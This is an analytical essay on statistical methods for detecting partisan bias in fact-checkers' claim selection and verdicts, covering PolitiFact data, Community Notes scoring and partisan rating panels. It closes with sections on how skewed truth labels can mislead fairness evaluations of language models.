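A checker who checks every claim with a suspicion of 40% or more will check 150 of Party A's claims and find 95 (63%) false. The same checker will check 400 of Party B's claims and find 320 (80%) false. The shares differ because Party B has many more claims far above the threshold.

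Outcome tests can also fail when a checker considers things other than falsehood. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2024) shows that the tests are logically invalid in a flexible model of decisions, where the outcome is only loosely tied to the choice. Fact-checking seems to fit that model, since PolitiFact also considers how prominent a speaker is and whether readers will wonder about a claim. If one party has more famous speakers, PolitiFact might check their claims on slight suspicion, which would lower the party's share found false without any political motive.

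### Estimating the thresholds directly

Simoiu and colleagues developed a *threshold test*, which tries to recover the thresholds themselves. It uses two relationships, which Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, write compactly. With P for the suspicion of a randomly chosen claim from a party and t for the threshold applied to that party:

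- share checked = Pr(P > t)
- share false among checked claims = E[P | P > t], the average suspicion of the claims above the threshold

The search rate and the share of searches that find contraband depend on three unknowns, the average suspicion, its spread and the threshold, so many combinations of the three fit the same two numbers. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of a red group and 64% of a blue group, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could come from thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, which would be discrimination against the red group. If the blue group's risks are more spread out, they could also come from thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would be discrimination against the blue group.

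The test narrows the possibilities by pooling data from many police departments. It assumes that each group's average risk in a department is, on a logit scale, the sum of a group term and a department term, and it treats the spread of risk similarly. Each group in each department still has its own threshold. A Bayesian model estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 North Carolina police departments. The estimated search thresholds averaged 15% for white drivers and 7% for black drivers. In Raleigh, where the totals look like PolitiFact's, police searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4% against 2%), and those searches found contraband more often (16% against 13%). The outcome test alone would suggest bias against white drivers. But the threshold test gave estimates of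 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates bias against black drivers. Similarly, a fact-checker could check Republicans more often, find a larger share of their claims false, and still be checking them on weaker suspicion than Democrats.

This test would be hard to apply to fact-checkers because two parties provide too little data. Fact-checking organisations, or PolitiFact's state offices, could take the place of police departments. Each organisation would supply four numbers, a checking rate and a share false for each party. But the model adds four unknowns for each organisation (two thresholds, an average and a spread) and two more for the difference between the parties. However many organisations take part, there are two more unknowns than numbers, so the answer would rest partly on the assumptions fed into the model. Simoiu and colleagues' version has enough data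 only with at least three groups and five departments. Adding independents or unaffiliated commentators as a third group might help, but the test would still need the total number of claims from each group.

### When the two tests agree

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) offers a simpler method, which uses the benchmark and outcome tests together. It proves that, under one condition, at least one of the two tests must be right, so if both suggest that a checker applies a lower threshold to Party B, it does.

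The condition is a *monotone likelihood ratio*, which means that Party B's share of the claims at each level of suspicion never reverses direction as suspicion rises. In the invented example, Party B makes 40% of the claims at the lowest level, 50% at both middle levels and 86% at the highest, so the condition holds.

The proof in Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint starts by assuming that the checker is not harder on Party B, which means B's threshold is at least as high as A's. There are two possibilities.

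- Party B's claims are the more suspicious. At any shared threshold, B's checked claims then turn out false at least as often as A's, and raising B's threshold only increases that share. The outcome test will not suggest bias against B.
- Party B's claims are the less suspicious. At any shared threshold, the checker then checks no larger a share of B's claims than of A's, and raising B's threshold only reduces that share. The benchmark test will not suggest bias against B.

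So a checker who isn't harder on Party B can't produce both results against it.

The condition can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other, as in Hedden's two rooms of coins. In an example from the preprint, a bank uses the same threshold for everyone. It lends to 50% of one group, 62% of whom repay, and to 38% of another, 67% of whom repay. Both tests wrongly suggest bias against the second group. The same could easily happen with political claims if one party's claims are more precise than the other's.

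Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and it held approximately in all four. Nobody seems to have checked the condition for political claims. In simulations with the same data, the combined test was nearly always right when it was conclusive, but it was often inconclusive when base rates were far apart, unless the discrimination was severe.

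The invented parties show why. Each row below uses the same claims, and only the thresholds change.

| Thresholds | A: claims checked | A: share false | B: claims checked | B: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for both parties | 150 | 63% | 400 | 80% |
| 40% for A, 20% for B | 150 | 63% | 500 | 70% |
| 20% for A, 40% for B | 250 | 50% | 400 | 80% |
| 60% for A, 20% for B | 50 | 90% | 500 | 70% |

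In the first three rows, the checker checks Party B more often and also finds more of its claims false, so the two tests disagree. But one of those checkers is fair, one is harder on Party B and one is harder on Party A. The tests agree only in the last row, where the double standard is extreme.

### PolitiFact from 2009 to 2013

*Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) counts PolitiFact's checks during Barack Obama's first term, using a language model to assign speakers to parties. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 Republican statements and 1,200 Democratic ones. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones Half True or lower. With samples this large, chance can't explain a gap of 13 points. Ostermeier's count for part of the same period, which doesn't treat Half True as false, had a wider gap.

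If the two parties made the same number of checkable claims, PolitiFact checked Republicans' claims 1.8 times as often as Democrats'. In that case, the benchmark test suggests a lower threshold for checking Republicans, but the outcome test suggests a higher one. Together, the tests are inconclusive, as in the first three rows of the table.

Republicans may well have made more claims, since they had a contested presidential primary in 2012 and the Democrats didn't. If they made more than 1.83 times as many checkable claims as Democrats, PolitiFact checked a smaller share of theirs, and both tests would indicate that it was too easy on Republicans. No denominator could make both tests indicate that it was too hard on them, because the Republican share found false is higher whatever the denominator is. Critics therefore can't use these totals to show conclusively that selection was unfair unless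 they first dispute the verdicts. PolitiFact may still have selected unfairly, since the second row of the table describes a checker who is harder on Party B and shows the same pattern.

### What a record of unchecked claims would add

Gaebler and Goel studied searches of people whom the police had already stopped, partly because that pool is well defined. They avoided studying the decision to stop someone because it's unclear who counts as exposed to it. The pool is similarly unclear when a fact-checker chooses from everything politicians say. Greene and colleagues want fact-checkers to keep a log of the statements they consider, which would provide a well-defined pool.

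Such records exist elsewhere. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* collected the stories that fact-checkers proposed at daily meetings over 18 months, including similar ones they left aside. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, started earlier in the process and collected every statement that news agencies reported from a set of Italian politicians. Their samples contain 62,918 statements by 86 politicians. Of these, 2,257 were verifiable, and 448 of those were incorrect. A similar collection for the US would give a real checking rate for each party.

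A log would be even more useful if someone rated how suspicious each proposed claim seemed before the check, ideally without seeing the speaker's name. The totals in the first two rows of the table show the same pattern, but an evaluator could tell the two checkers apart from a log with these ratings. At a suspicion of 30%, the fair checker checks none of either party's claims, while the checker who is harder on Party B checks all 100 of Party B's and none of Party A's. The ratings would also show whether the likelihood ratio is monotone, and a random check of rejected claims would show whether the ratings are accurate for both parties.

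Without a log, an evaluator can compare several fact-checkers who choose claims from the same politicians. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) did this for the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all of which belong to media outlets. They were less likely to check people and organisations on their own outlet's side. Since all six faced the same pool of claims, a difference between them can't come from one side talking more. But because the study compares the outlets only with one another, it would miss a lean that all six shared.

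### If politicians respond to being checked

So far we have treated the supply of false claims as fixed. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois drop that assumption and reach a conclusion much less favorable to PolitiFact.

In the model, a Democrat and a Republican argue over an issue. Sometimes only one of them has a true fact to cite, and sometimes both do. A politician without one can either admit it and lose or make one up. If both cite a fact, true or invented, the fact-checker checks one of the two claims and publishes the truth about it. Voters then choose, influenced partly by a random swing in popularity. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers a *shame cost*, the damage to their reputation.

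If a neutral checker, who only wants to catch falsehoods, always checked the Republican, the Republican would stop inventing facts while the unchecked Democrat invented them freely. The checker would then catch more falsehoods by switching to the Democrat. The situation is stable only when both politicians' facts are equally likely to be false, so that the checker has no reason to prefer either. A neutral checker should therefore find the same share of each politician's checked facts false, even if one politician lacks true facts much more often.

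Suppose, for example, that out of 100 issues, only the Democrat has a true fact on 60, only the Republican has one on 20, and both do on 20. Suppose also that shame counts a tenth as much as winning. With a neutral checker, the Democrat invents a fact on all 20 issues where she lacks one, and the Republican does so on 20 of the 60 where he lacks one. There are then 60 issues on which both cite a fact, and each is wrong on 20 of them, or a third.

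The checking rate has to leave the Republican indifferent between inventing a fact and admitting defeat. If the checker confirms the Democrat's fact rather than checking the Republican's, voters give the Republican's fact a 50% chance of being true, and the Republican wins a quarter of the time. If s is the chance that the Republican's fact is checked, the expected loss from being checked, 0.1 × s, must equal the expected gain from not being checked, 0.25 × (1 − s), so s is 71%. In this model, a neutral checker can therefore check one party more often than the other, but will find the same share of each party's checked facts false.

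Two kinds of bias can produce the pattern in PolitiFact's archive. In the first, the checker values catching a Democrat somewhat more than catching a Republican. This could happen without hostility if the readers lean left and are more exposed to Democratic falsehoods. Because catching the Republican is worth less, this checker keeps checking both politicians only if the Republican's facts are false more often, so the Republican can invent more of them. If catching the Democrat is worth twice as much, the Republican in the example invents 40 facts instead of 20, while the Democrat still invents 20. In the second kind of bias, the checker gains from exposing Republican falsehoods and from *confirming* Democratic truths. The table shows both kinds for the same 100 issues.

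| Checker | Checks that go to the Republican | Republican share false | Democratic share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| Catching a Democrat is worth twice as much as catching a Republican | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Confirming a true Democratic fact is worth two-thirds as much as catching a Republican | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |

The last two checkers lean in opposite directions but publish the same mix of results. So even if the model is right, the archive can't show which way PolitiFact leans. Both explanations require a low shame cost, and the first also requires that Republicans lack true facts more often than Democrats. A checker who wants to expose Democrats and confirm Republicans never produces the observed pattern.

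In the example, the best policy for voters is to check the Republican 83% of the time, which is just enough to stop the Republican from inventing facts. The Democrat would go on inventing them. An outsider would see a checker who checks the Republican five times as often as the Democrat and never catches the Republican lying, and both the benchmark and outcome tests would indicate discrimination against Republicans. The checker would indeed be applying a double standard, but in this model voters gain from it.

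### Do the assumptions hold?

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that PolitiFact's pattern is inconsistent with an impartial fact-checker. I don't think the evidence supports that, mainly because of how the model treats deterrence and suspicion.

**Deterrence.** Mattozzi and colleagues have the best evidence that fact-checks change politicians' behaviour. Over ten weeks in 2021, the Italian fact-checker Pagella Politica let them randomly choose its targets from mid-ranking members of parliament who had just said something incorrect. The ten politicians it checked then made fewer incorrect statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Unchecked politicians in the same pool also improved, though on average less than half as much, so some of the drop was probably a natural return to normal after a bad week.

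This is real deterrence, but the model works only if politicians respond so strongly to the *chance* of a check that any difference between the parties disappears. The experiment measured the response to an actual check, and found no sign that party colleagues changed their behaviour. In the US, where most members of Congress get no checks at all, it's hard to see how a few checks of famous Republicans would discipline the rest. An earlier experiment also gives the model little support. As Mattozzi and colleagues recount, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters about fact-checking to state legislators in nine states. News outlets then questioned the recipients' statements less often, but there was no significant change in how often fact-checkers did.

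Timing may weaken deterrence further. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* argues that falsehoods become more attractive as an election approaches, because the check may come too late to matter. The model also leaves out the option of making unverifiable statements. The Italian politicians made a larger share of these after a check, and they made no more correct statements. A party under heavy scrutiny might therefore become vaguer instead of more accurate, which would reduce its count of checkable claims without equalising anything between the parties.

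A similar dispute arose earlier in research on policing. In 2001 John Knowles and colleagues argued that if drivers adjust to the risk of a search, unbiased police will have equal success rates for every group, which would make Becker's outcome test valid. Critics replied that the argument requires every driver to know the chance of being searched, and Gaebler and Goel note that the key assumption has been hard to reconcile with the data.

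In Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's model, the checker sees only who is speaking. They rule out choosing claims that are likelier to be false for one side than the other, because that would violate fact-checkers' guidelines. But PolitiFact looks for individual claims that seem wrong. In the invented example, a checker who does this with the same threshold for both parties finds 63% of one party's checked claims false and 80% of the other's. That checker is neutral by Becker's definition, and the gap is only infra-marginality. Strong deterrence might equalise the borderline claims, but the averages could still differ.

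The checker's motive matters too. Greene and colleagues report that Adair described PolitiFact as aiming to balance checks across parties. Suppose a checker wants 400 checks from each of the invented parties. To reach 400 for Party A, it has to add 150 claims that it considers only 10% likely to be false. It then finds 35% of Party A's checked claims false, compared with 80% of Party B's. This checker is applying a double standard against the more accurate party, but it is doing so because it wants to look fair.

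The model also can't reproduce PolitiFact's percentages. It assumes that at least one politician has a true fact, so the two shares found false can't add up to more than 100%, but PolitiFact's add up to 125%. Counting Half True as true would lower that total. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois set out only to match the direction of the gap. They also show that a neutral checker still doesn't produce the pattern when both politicians may lack a true fact, but they don't rework the two biased cases for that situation.

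Both the economists' tests and the model treat the verdicts as correct. That is reasonable for police searches, where officers either find contraband or don't. A PolitiFact rating, however, is a judgment. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois defend the ratings by citing studies in which fact-checkers agree with one another, but Uscinski has argued that shared bias could equally explain such agreement.

PolitiFact put about 1,520 of the 2,200 Republican statements it checked on the false side. That number would have to fall to about 1,230 to match the Democratic share of 56%. Rating errors could therefore explain the whole gap if PolitiFact had wrongly put about 290 true Republican statements on the false side, or 13% of all its Republican checks, and had made no such errors about Democrats. Half True counts as false here, so each error could be as small as rating a Mostly True statement Half True.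 If there were more errors than that, and Republicans were also checked at a higher rate, both tests would indicate that PolitiFact had checked Republicans on weaker suspicion.

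## Finding truth labels that neither side controls

Wrong truth labels can distort a test of a language model, just as wrong verdicts can distort PolitiFact's party counts. The wrong labels are harder to notice because the evaluator uses the labels to decide which of the model's verdicts count as errors.

Suppose labellers get every Party A claim right but mark 10% of Party B's 600 true claims as false. Party B then has 460 claims labelled false, of which only 400 are false. A perfect model flags those 400. Measured against the labels, it seems to miss 60 of Party B's 460 "false" claims (13%) and none of Party A's, so it looks lenient towards Party B. A model that has learned the labellers' bias flags all 460 and gets a perfect score, although it wrongly flags a tenth of Party B's true claims.

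The table gives the figures for Party B, assuming the even-handed model from the running example treats the 60 mislabelled claims like any other true claims.

| Model | Real miss rate | Real false positive rate | Miss rate against the labels | False positive rate against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Even-handed | 20% | 10% | 29% | 10% |
| Shares the labellers' bias | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

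A vendor who sees the even-handed model miss 29% for Party B and 20% for Party A might make it stricter on Party B until the two figures match, which would introduce a bias. The vendor couldn't detect this bias with any metric computed from these labels. Error rates, precision and calibration all compare the model with the labels, so a model that copies the labels does well on all of them. A larger test set would only make the vendor more confident in the wrong answer.

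Labels with the same error rate for both parties can also mislead. If the labellers also mark 10% of Party A's true claims as false, they add 80 claims to Party A's 200 false ones. The perfect model then seems to miss 29% of Party A's "false" claims and 13% of Party B's, so it now looks lenient towards Party A. This happens because mislabelled claims make up a larger share of the "false" claims for the party with fewer real falsehoods.

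### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

An evaluator can start by checking whether a second fact-checker reaches the same verdict. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had rated only one statement in ten. According to the conservative outlet The Washington Stand, the two gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of the 77 claims they shared, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the Half True to Mostly False range.

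Other comparisons found much higher agreement between fact-checkers. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* found agreement of between 95% and 100% on 150 claims from campaign advertisements in 2008 and 2012. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* found one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, after adjusting for minor differences in rating.

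These results differ mostly because they measure different things. Markowitz and colleagues, for example, found that the Post and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether a statement by Donald Trump was false, but their ratings of its severity had a correlation of only 0.45. Some of that agreement was inevitable, since the Post's database contained only false or misleading statements. Better evidence of agreement is that only one of the 64 statements PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True appeared in that database.

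Fact-checkers may also agree so often because they choose claims they can settle. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, gave three professional fact-checkers 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of the articles. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 for non-political articles, but 0.56 for political ones, which a test of political bias depends on.

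Uscinski objects that fact-checkers may share a political bias, and even perfect agreement between them wouldn't rule that out. Suppose two fact-checkers each mark 10% of Party B's 600 true claims as false. If their errors are independent, they will make the same mistake on about 6 claims and contradict each other on about 108. If both trust the same slanted sources, they could make the same mistake on all 60 and never contradict each other. One conflict in 749 therefore rules out frequent independent errors, but not shared ones.

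Agreement between fact-checkers is more informative when they lean in different directions. When the French fact-checkers that Louis-Sidois studied do check someone on their own outlet's side, they are more likely to rate the statement correct, and US fact-checkers show similar differences. Outlets may be choosing more accurate statements from their allies, or they may be judging their allies more gently. Claims that two opposed outlets both checked would help separate these explanations, because the choice of claims couldn't explain a difference in verdicts on the same claim.

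Fewer fact-checkers are now available for a second opinion. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and ten that started. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

### Panels with members from both parties

Another approach avoids using professionals' labels. Mosleh and colleagues took this approach in their 2024 study of Twitter suspensions, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, then sampled 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

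To see whether the groups had behaved differently, the researchers looked at the links each user had shared in the month before the election. They used 60 news sites, the 20 most shared in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers and a politically balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats rated how trustworthy each site was. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user.

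A panel with equal numbers from each party gives accurate average ratings if partisan errors cancel. Suppose a claim that helps Party B deserves a rating of 0.8 out of 1. If Party A's supporters give it 0.6 and Party B's give it 1.0, the average is right. But if they give it 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, which is unfair to Party B. Allen and colleagues think partisans will probably err symmetrically, but the average alone can't show whether they did.

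Separate ratings from each party are more useful here. If each party's supporters favour their own side, the deserved rating lies between the two averages, and a gap that appears whichever party's ratings are used is hard to blame on partisan raters. Mosleh and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the Republicans' ratings, and the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links, which anti-Republican bias in the panel can't easily explain. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the New York Post and the Daily Mail scored relatively well, alongside the New York Times, so the ratings don't seem to simply follow liberal preferences.

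#### A simulated neutral policy

The researchers also simulated a policy that ignores politics. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, each low-quality link carries a 1% chance of suspension. A user who shares k such links is then suspended with probability

1 − 0.99^k

Under this policy, a user who shares ten links has a 9.6% chance of suspension and one who shares forty has a 33% chance, about 3.5 times the risk for four times the links. Across the real users, the policy would suspend 2.41 times as many people from the Trump group as from the Biden group. Using the fact-checkers' ratings instead of the panel's gave an equivalent result.

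The gap between the simulated ratio of 2.41 and the real ratio of 4.4 isn't a measure of Twitter's bias, because it depends partly on the assumed 1% chance of suspension per link. At a very low chance, the simulated ratio approaches the ratio of the groups' average link counts, while at a very high chance it approaches the ratio of users who shared any such link. The Trump group's accounts also looked more likely to be bots, which gave Twitter a separate reason to suspend them.

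Techdirt concludes that people were suspended for sharing nonsense, not for their ideology. That goes beyond the evidence, because politics and link-sharing were so closely correlated in this sample. Mosleh is more careful and acknowledges that the analysis can't rule out some bias by the platform.

#### Rating a site is not rating a claim

The study's most serious weakness here is that it labels websites rather than individual articles. If a user shares 20 links to a low-rated site and 14 of the stories are accurate, the measure still counts 20 low-quality links. Another user could share a misleading headline from a respected newspaper and add nothing to the count. Allen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Twitter study, consider publisher ratings too coarse to classify articles reliably.

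They add that people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they haven't heard of. This is a problem for the Republican-only check as well. The worst-rated sites included Before It's News and Real News Right Now, and a Republican might give such sites low ratings because they are unfamiliar. If Trump supporters share more links from small sites, both parties' ratings will count against them, regardless of the stories' content.

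Other data answer part of this objection. Mosleh and colleagues found the same association in seven more datasets from 2016 to 2023. In one of these, a survey experiment in 16 countries that used claims instead of websites, conservatives shared more unambiguously false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. But someone had to choose those claims, and pandemic falsehoods may have appealed to the right more than falsehoods on other subjects would. The researchers also warn that people who share content online don't represent the public, and that the pattern may differ at other times.

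Panels can also rate individual articles. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to each judge the headlines and opening lines of 20 of the 207 Facebook articles. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating from eight people, balanced by party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. That wasn't significantly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62 with one another. With 22 people, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rose to 0.66. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article, so an evaluator could afford to have thousands of articles rated.

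The participants also couldn't choose what to rate, which makes it harder for partisans to coordinate against a story. But the study uses fact-checkers as its standard, so a high correlation doesn't show that either group is right. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, which could result from better judgment among Democrats or a liberal lean among the fact-checkers.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

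Community Notes on X sets a stricter condition than a balanced average, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula at its core. In words:

**predicted rating = constant + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)**

A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The system finds the values for raters and notes that best fit all the ratings, and pulls those values towards zero for raters and notes with little data. It has no data on anyone's party. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together on a line, and other researchers have found that this line matches the left-right divide in 13 countries. Whether a note is published depends mainly on its helpfulness, which is the part of its support that positions on the line don't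 explain.

For example, suppose left-leaning raters have position +1, right-leaning raters have position −1, and the constant is 0.5. Left-leaning raters give Note X an average of 0.9 and right-leaning raters give it 0.3, while both groups give Note Y 0.7. If 80% of the raters lean left, Note X has the higher plain average, 0.78 against 0.70. The formula attributes the difference between the groups to Note X's position (0.3), which leaves a helpfulness of 0.1. Note Y gets a position of zero and a helpfulness of 0.2, so it ranks higher, and recruiting more left-leaning raters wouldn't change that order.

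Renault and colleagues used published notes as labels for 2023 and early 2024, and found 2.3 times as many on Republican posts as on Democratic ones. Users proposed 218,382 notes, with 1.5 times as many on Republican posts. The system then rated 10.41% of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.78% of those on Democratic posts, a ratio of 1.54. Multiplying these two ratios gives the overall ratio of 2.3.

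The ratio of 1.5 depends on whom the writers chose to target, and writers do choose by party. Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.54 between a writer's position on the political line and the positions of that writer's notes. Writers proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account in the period, and 13 reached helpful status. An evaluator who doesn't trust the writers' choices at all can ignore the ratio and use only the difference in success rates. That difference remained when Renault and colleagues controlled for the topic and for the poster's follower count, verified status and number of posts.

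But comparing success rates is an outcome test, so infra-marginality can distort it. Writers could be stricter with Republicans and still succeed more often against them if Republican falsehoods were more blatant. The success rates also don't measure the parties' base rates.

Renault and colleagues used a random sample of posts to check who posts more, but that sample gives a post that nobody read the same weight as one that millions saw. Notes presumably go to posts that attract attention, so if Republican posts reached more people on X in those years, they would get more notes even if they were equally accurate. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers assigned users to parties. When they used only one of their two methods based on social connections, the gap was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method, instead of 2.3.

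#### What the scoring leaves out

Community Notes is only as neutral as its raters and the single line of disagreement it models allow. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's published code without a small fraction of these highly active raters, a substantially different set of notes appeared. Any single note is therefore an unreliable label, but this instability would distort a count of notes by party only if the notes that depend on these raters fall more on one side.

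The line can also miss a disagreement between raters. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second division, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a note that quotes a public health agency could persuade raters from both parties and still go unpublished because people who distrust such agencies reject it. If so, published notes undercount the falsehoods of whichever party's claims more often need such sources to correct them. Republicans' share of the published notes is already highest on health, at 81.9%.

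Some evidence suggests that the scoring changes how people take part. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared the programme before and after it adopted the algorithm in March 2022, and found that contributors and notes were less divided afterwards, while note quality was unchanged. But the programme was growing fast in those months, so new members may account for some of the change.

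No scoring rule can assess a post that never receives a note, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out in discussing bias by omission. *Request a Note* found that political posts were less likely than others to get a note after users asked for one. The party gap that Renault and colleagues found also comes from one platform over 18 months, while a Democrat was president.

### What to do with the claims nobody agrees on

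Any rule that requires agreement will drop the most disputed claims, and this may affect the parties unequally. Suppose Party A makes 200 false claims, of which 100 are plain errors and 100 are defended by its supporters, while Party B makes 400, of which 100 are plain errors and 300 are defended. A cross-party panel agrees to call 80% of the plain errors false, but only 10% of the defended claims. It therefore labels 90 of Party A's claims false and 110 of Party B's. Party B makes twice as many false claims as Party A, but the panel labels only about 1.2 times as many of its claims false. If most of the defended claims were Party A's, the error would favor Party A instead.

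Dropping disputed claims also makes a biased model look better if its bias is strongest on the subjects people argue about. An evaluator should therefore keep these claims, report how many come from each party, and calculate how much they could change the result.

Take the even-handed model's 380 flags on Party B's claims, and suppose the panel can't agree on 100 of the 1,000:

| Panel's verdict on Party B's claims | Claims | Flagged by the model |
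|---|---|---|
| Agreed true | 550 | 55 |
| Agreed false | 350 | 280 |
| Disputed | 100 | 45 |

On the agreed claims, the false positive rate is 55/550, or 10%. With the disputed claims included, the rate is lowest if the model is right about all of them, so that the 45 it flagged are false and the other 55 are true. That gives 55/605, or 9%. If the model is wrong about all of them, the rate is 100/595, or 17%. A vendor who reports only the 10% hides the possibility that the model wrongly flags Party B's true claims at 1.7 times that rate. If the range is too wide to support a decision, the evaluator needs better labels for the disputed claims, because adding more claims of the same kind won't narrow it.

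### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Researchers can sometimes work out how often labellers are wrong without knowing a single correct answer. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It is a *latent-class model*, which treats the truth of each claim as a hidden category.

The idea is easiest to see if each labeller is equally likely to err on true and false claims. Let e₁ and e₂ be two labellers' error rates. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

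agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

**2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)**

With two labellers, there is one equation and two unknowns. A third labeller adds one unknown but two equations, so the evaluator can solve for all three error rates. Suppose Labellers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of claims, and each agrees with Labeller 3 on 74%. The left-hand sides are then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying the two equations that involve Labeller 1 and dividing by the other gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.64/0.48 = 0.64, so Labeller 1 is wrong 10% of the time. So is Labeller 2, and Labeller 3 is wrong 20% of the time. (The equations would also fit labellers who are wrong 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that they do better than chance.)

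Dawid and Skene's version lets each labeller have separate error rates for true and false claims. The method starts from the majority verdict on each claim, estimates every labeller's error rates from it, and uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. Careful labellers end up with more influence than careless ones. Three labellers are just enough here too, since their eight possible combinations of verdicts supply seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per labeller and the base rate).

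#### Why shared errors defeat the method

All of this depends on the labellers making their mistakes independently. Suppose three labellers share the bias from the start of this section, so that all of them believe 60 of Party B's 600 true claims are false. Each also makes random slips on 10% of claims. Each labeller then wrongly marks 108 of Party B's true claims as false, or 18%. That is 54 slips among the 540 claims they see correctly, plus 54 of the 60 they believe are false. For Party A, the real figure is 10%. But any two labellers still agree on 82% of Party B's claims, and the method gives each labeller an error rate of 10% for both parties, because the hidden category it recovers is what the labellers jointly believe.

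Adding one dissenting labeller doesn't help. If a fourth labeller gets everything right, including the 60 claims, the method still follows the majority and estimates that the fourth labeller misses 13% of Party B's false claims. The perfect model in the opening example was misjudged in the same way.

Two labellers from each side are a better choice. If one pair shares an error that the other doesn't, the verdicts split two against two more often than they would if errors were independent, and the model fits badly. The evaluator then knows that one pair shares an error, but not which pair. Community Notes handles the same problem by assigning each rater and note a position, and it attributes errors that follow the main political divide to those positions. An error common to both camps still counts towards a note's helpfulness.

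### Letting events or agreed rules decide

For some questions, a later event can supply the label, so neither side's labellers have to. For example, before a jobs report comes out, an evaluator can ask a model how likely unemployment is to exceed a given figure under a Party A president, and write down which number will settle the question. The answer doesn't exist yet, so the model can't have memorised a partisan account of it. The evaluator then writes as many questions where a "yes" would please Party A as questions where it would please Party B, and checks whether the model's probabilities are equally well calibrated on both sets.

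This removes the labeller's bias but not the question-writer's. It also needs a lot of questions, because an event with a stated chance of 60% should fail to happen 40% of the time. Suppose the events that a model rates 60% likely happen 60% of the time when they favour one party and 50% when they favour the other. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that difference takes about 385 such questions per party. The test also measures only forecasting. A model can predict unemployment fairly and still misjudge what a senator said last week, just as it can pass a test built from official statistics and fail on slogans.

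Some claims about the present also get settled later, by a recount, a court ruling or the release of documents. The evaluator has to list these claims beforehand, because someone who looks afterwards for claims that proved wrong will remember the other side's more easily.

When no event will settle a claim, critics from both sides can agree on rules for judging claims before they see them. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. It suits fact-checking because many disputes over verdicts are about standards. For example, Trump once said, "I've won awards on environmental protection." As Markowitz and colleagues recount, the Washington Post gave this its worst rating, four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact called it Half True, because Trump had received a personal award for donating land in New York. The two disagreed about how to treat an exaggeration with some basis in fact, not about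 the award itself, and a written rule could have settled that beforehand.

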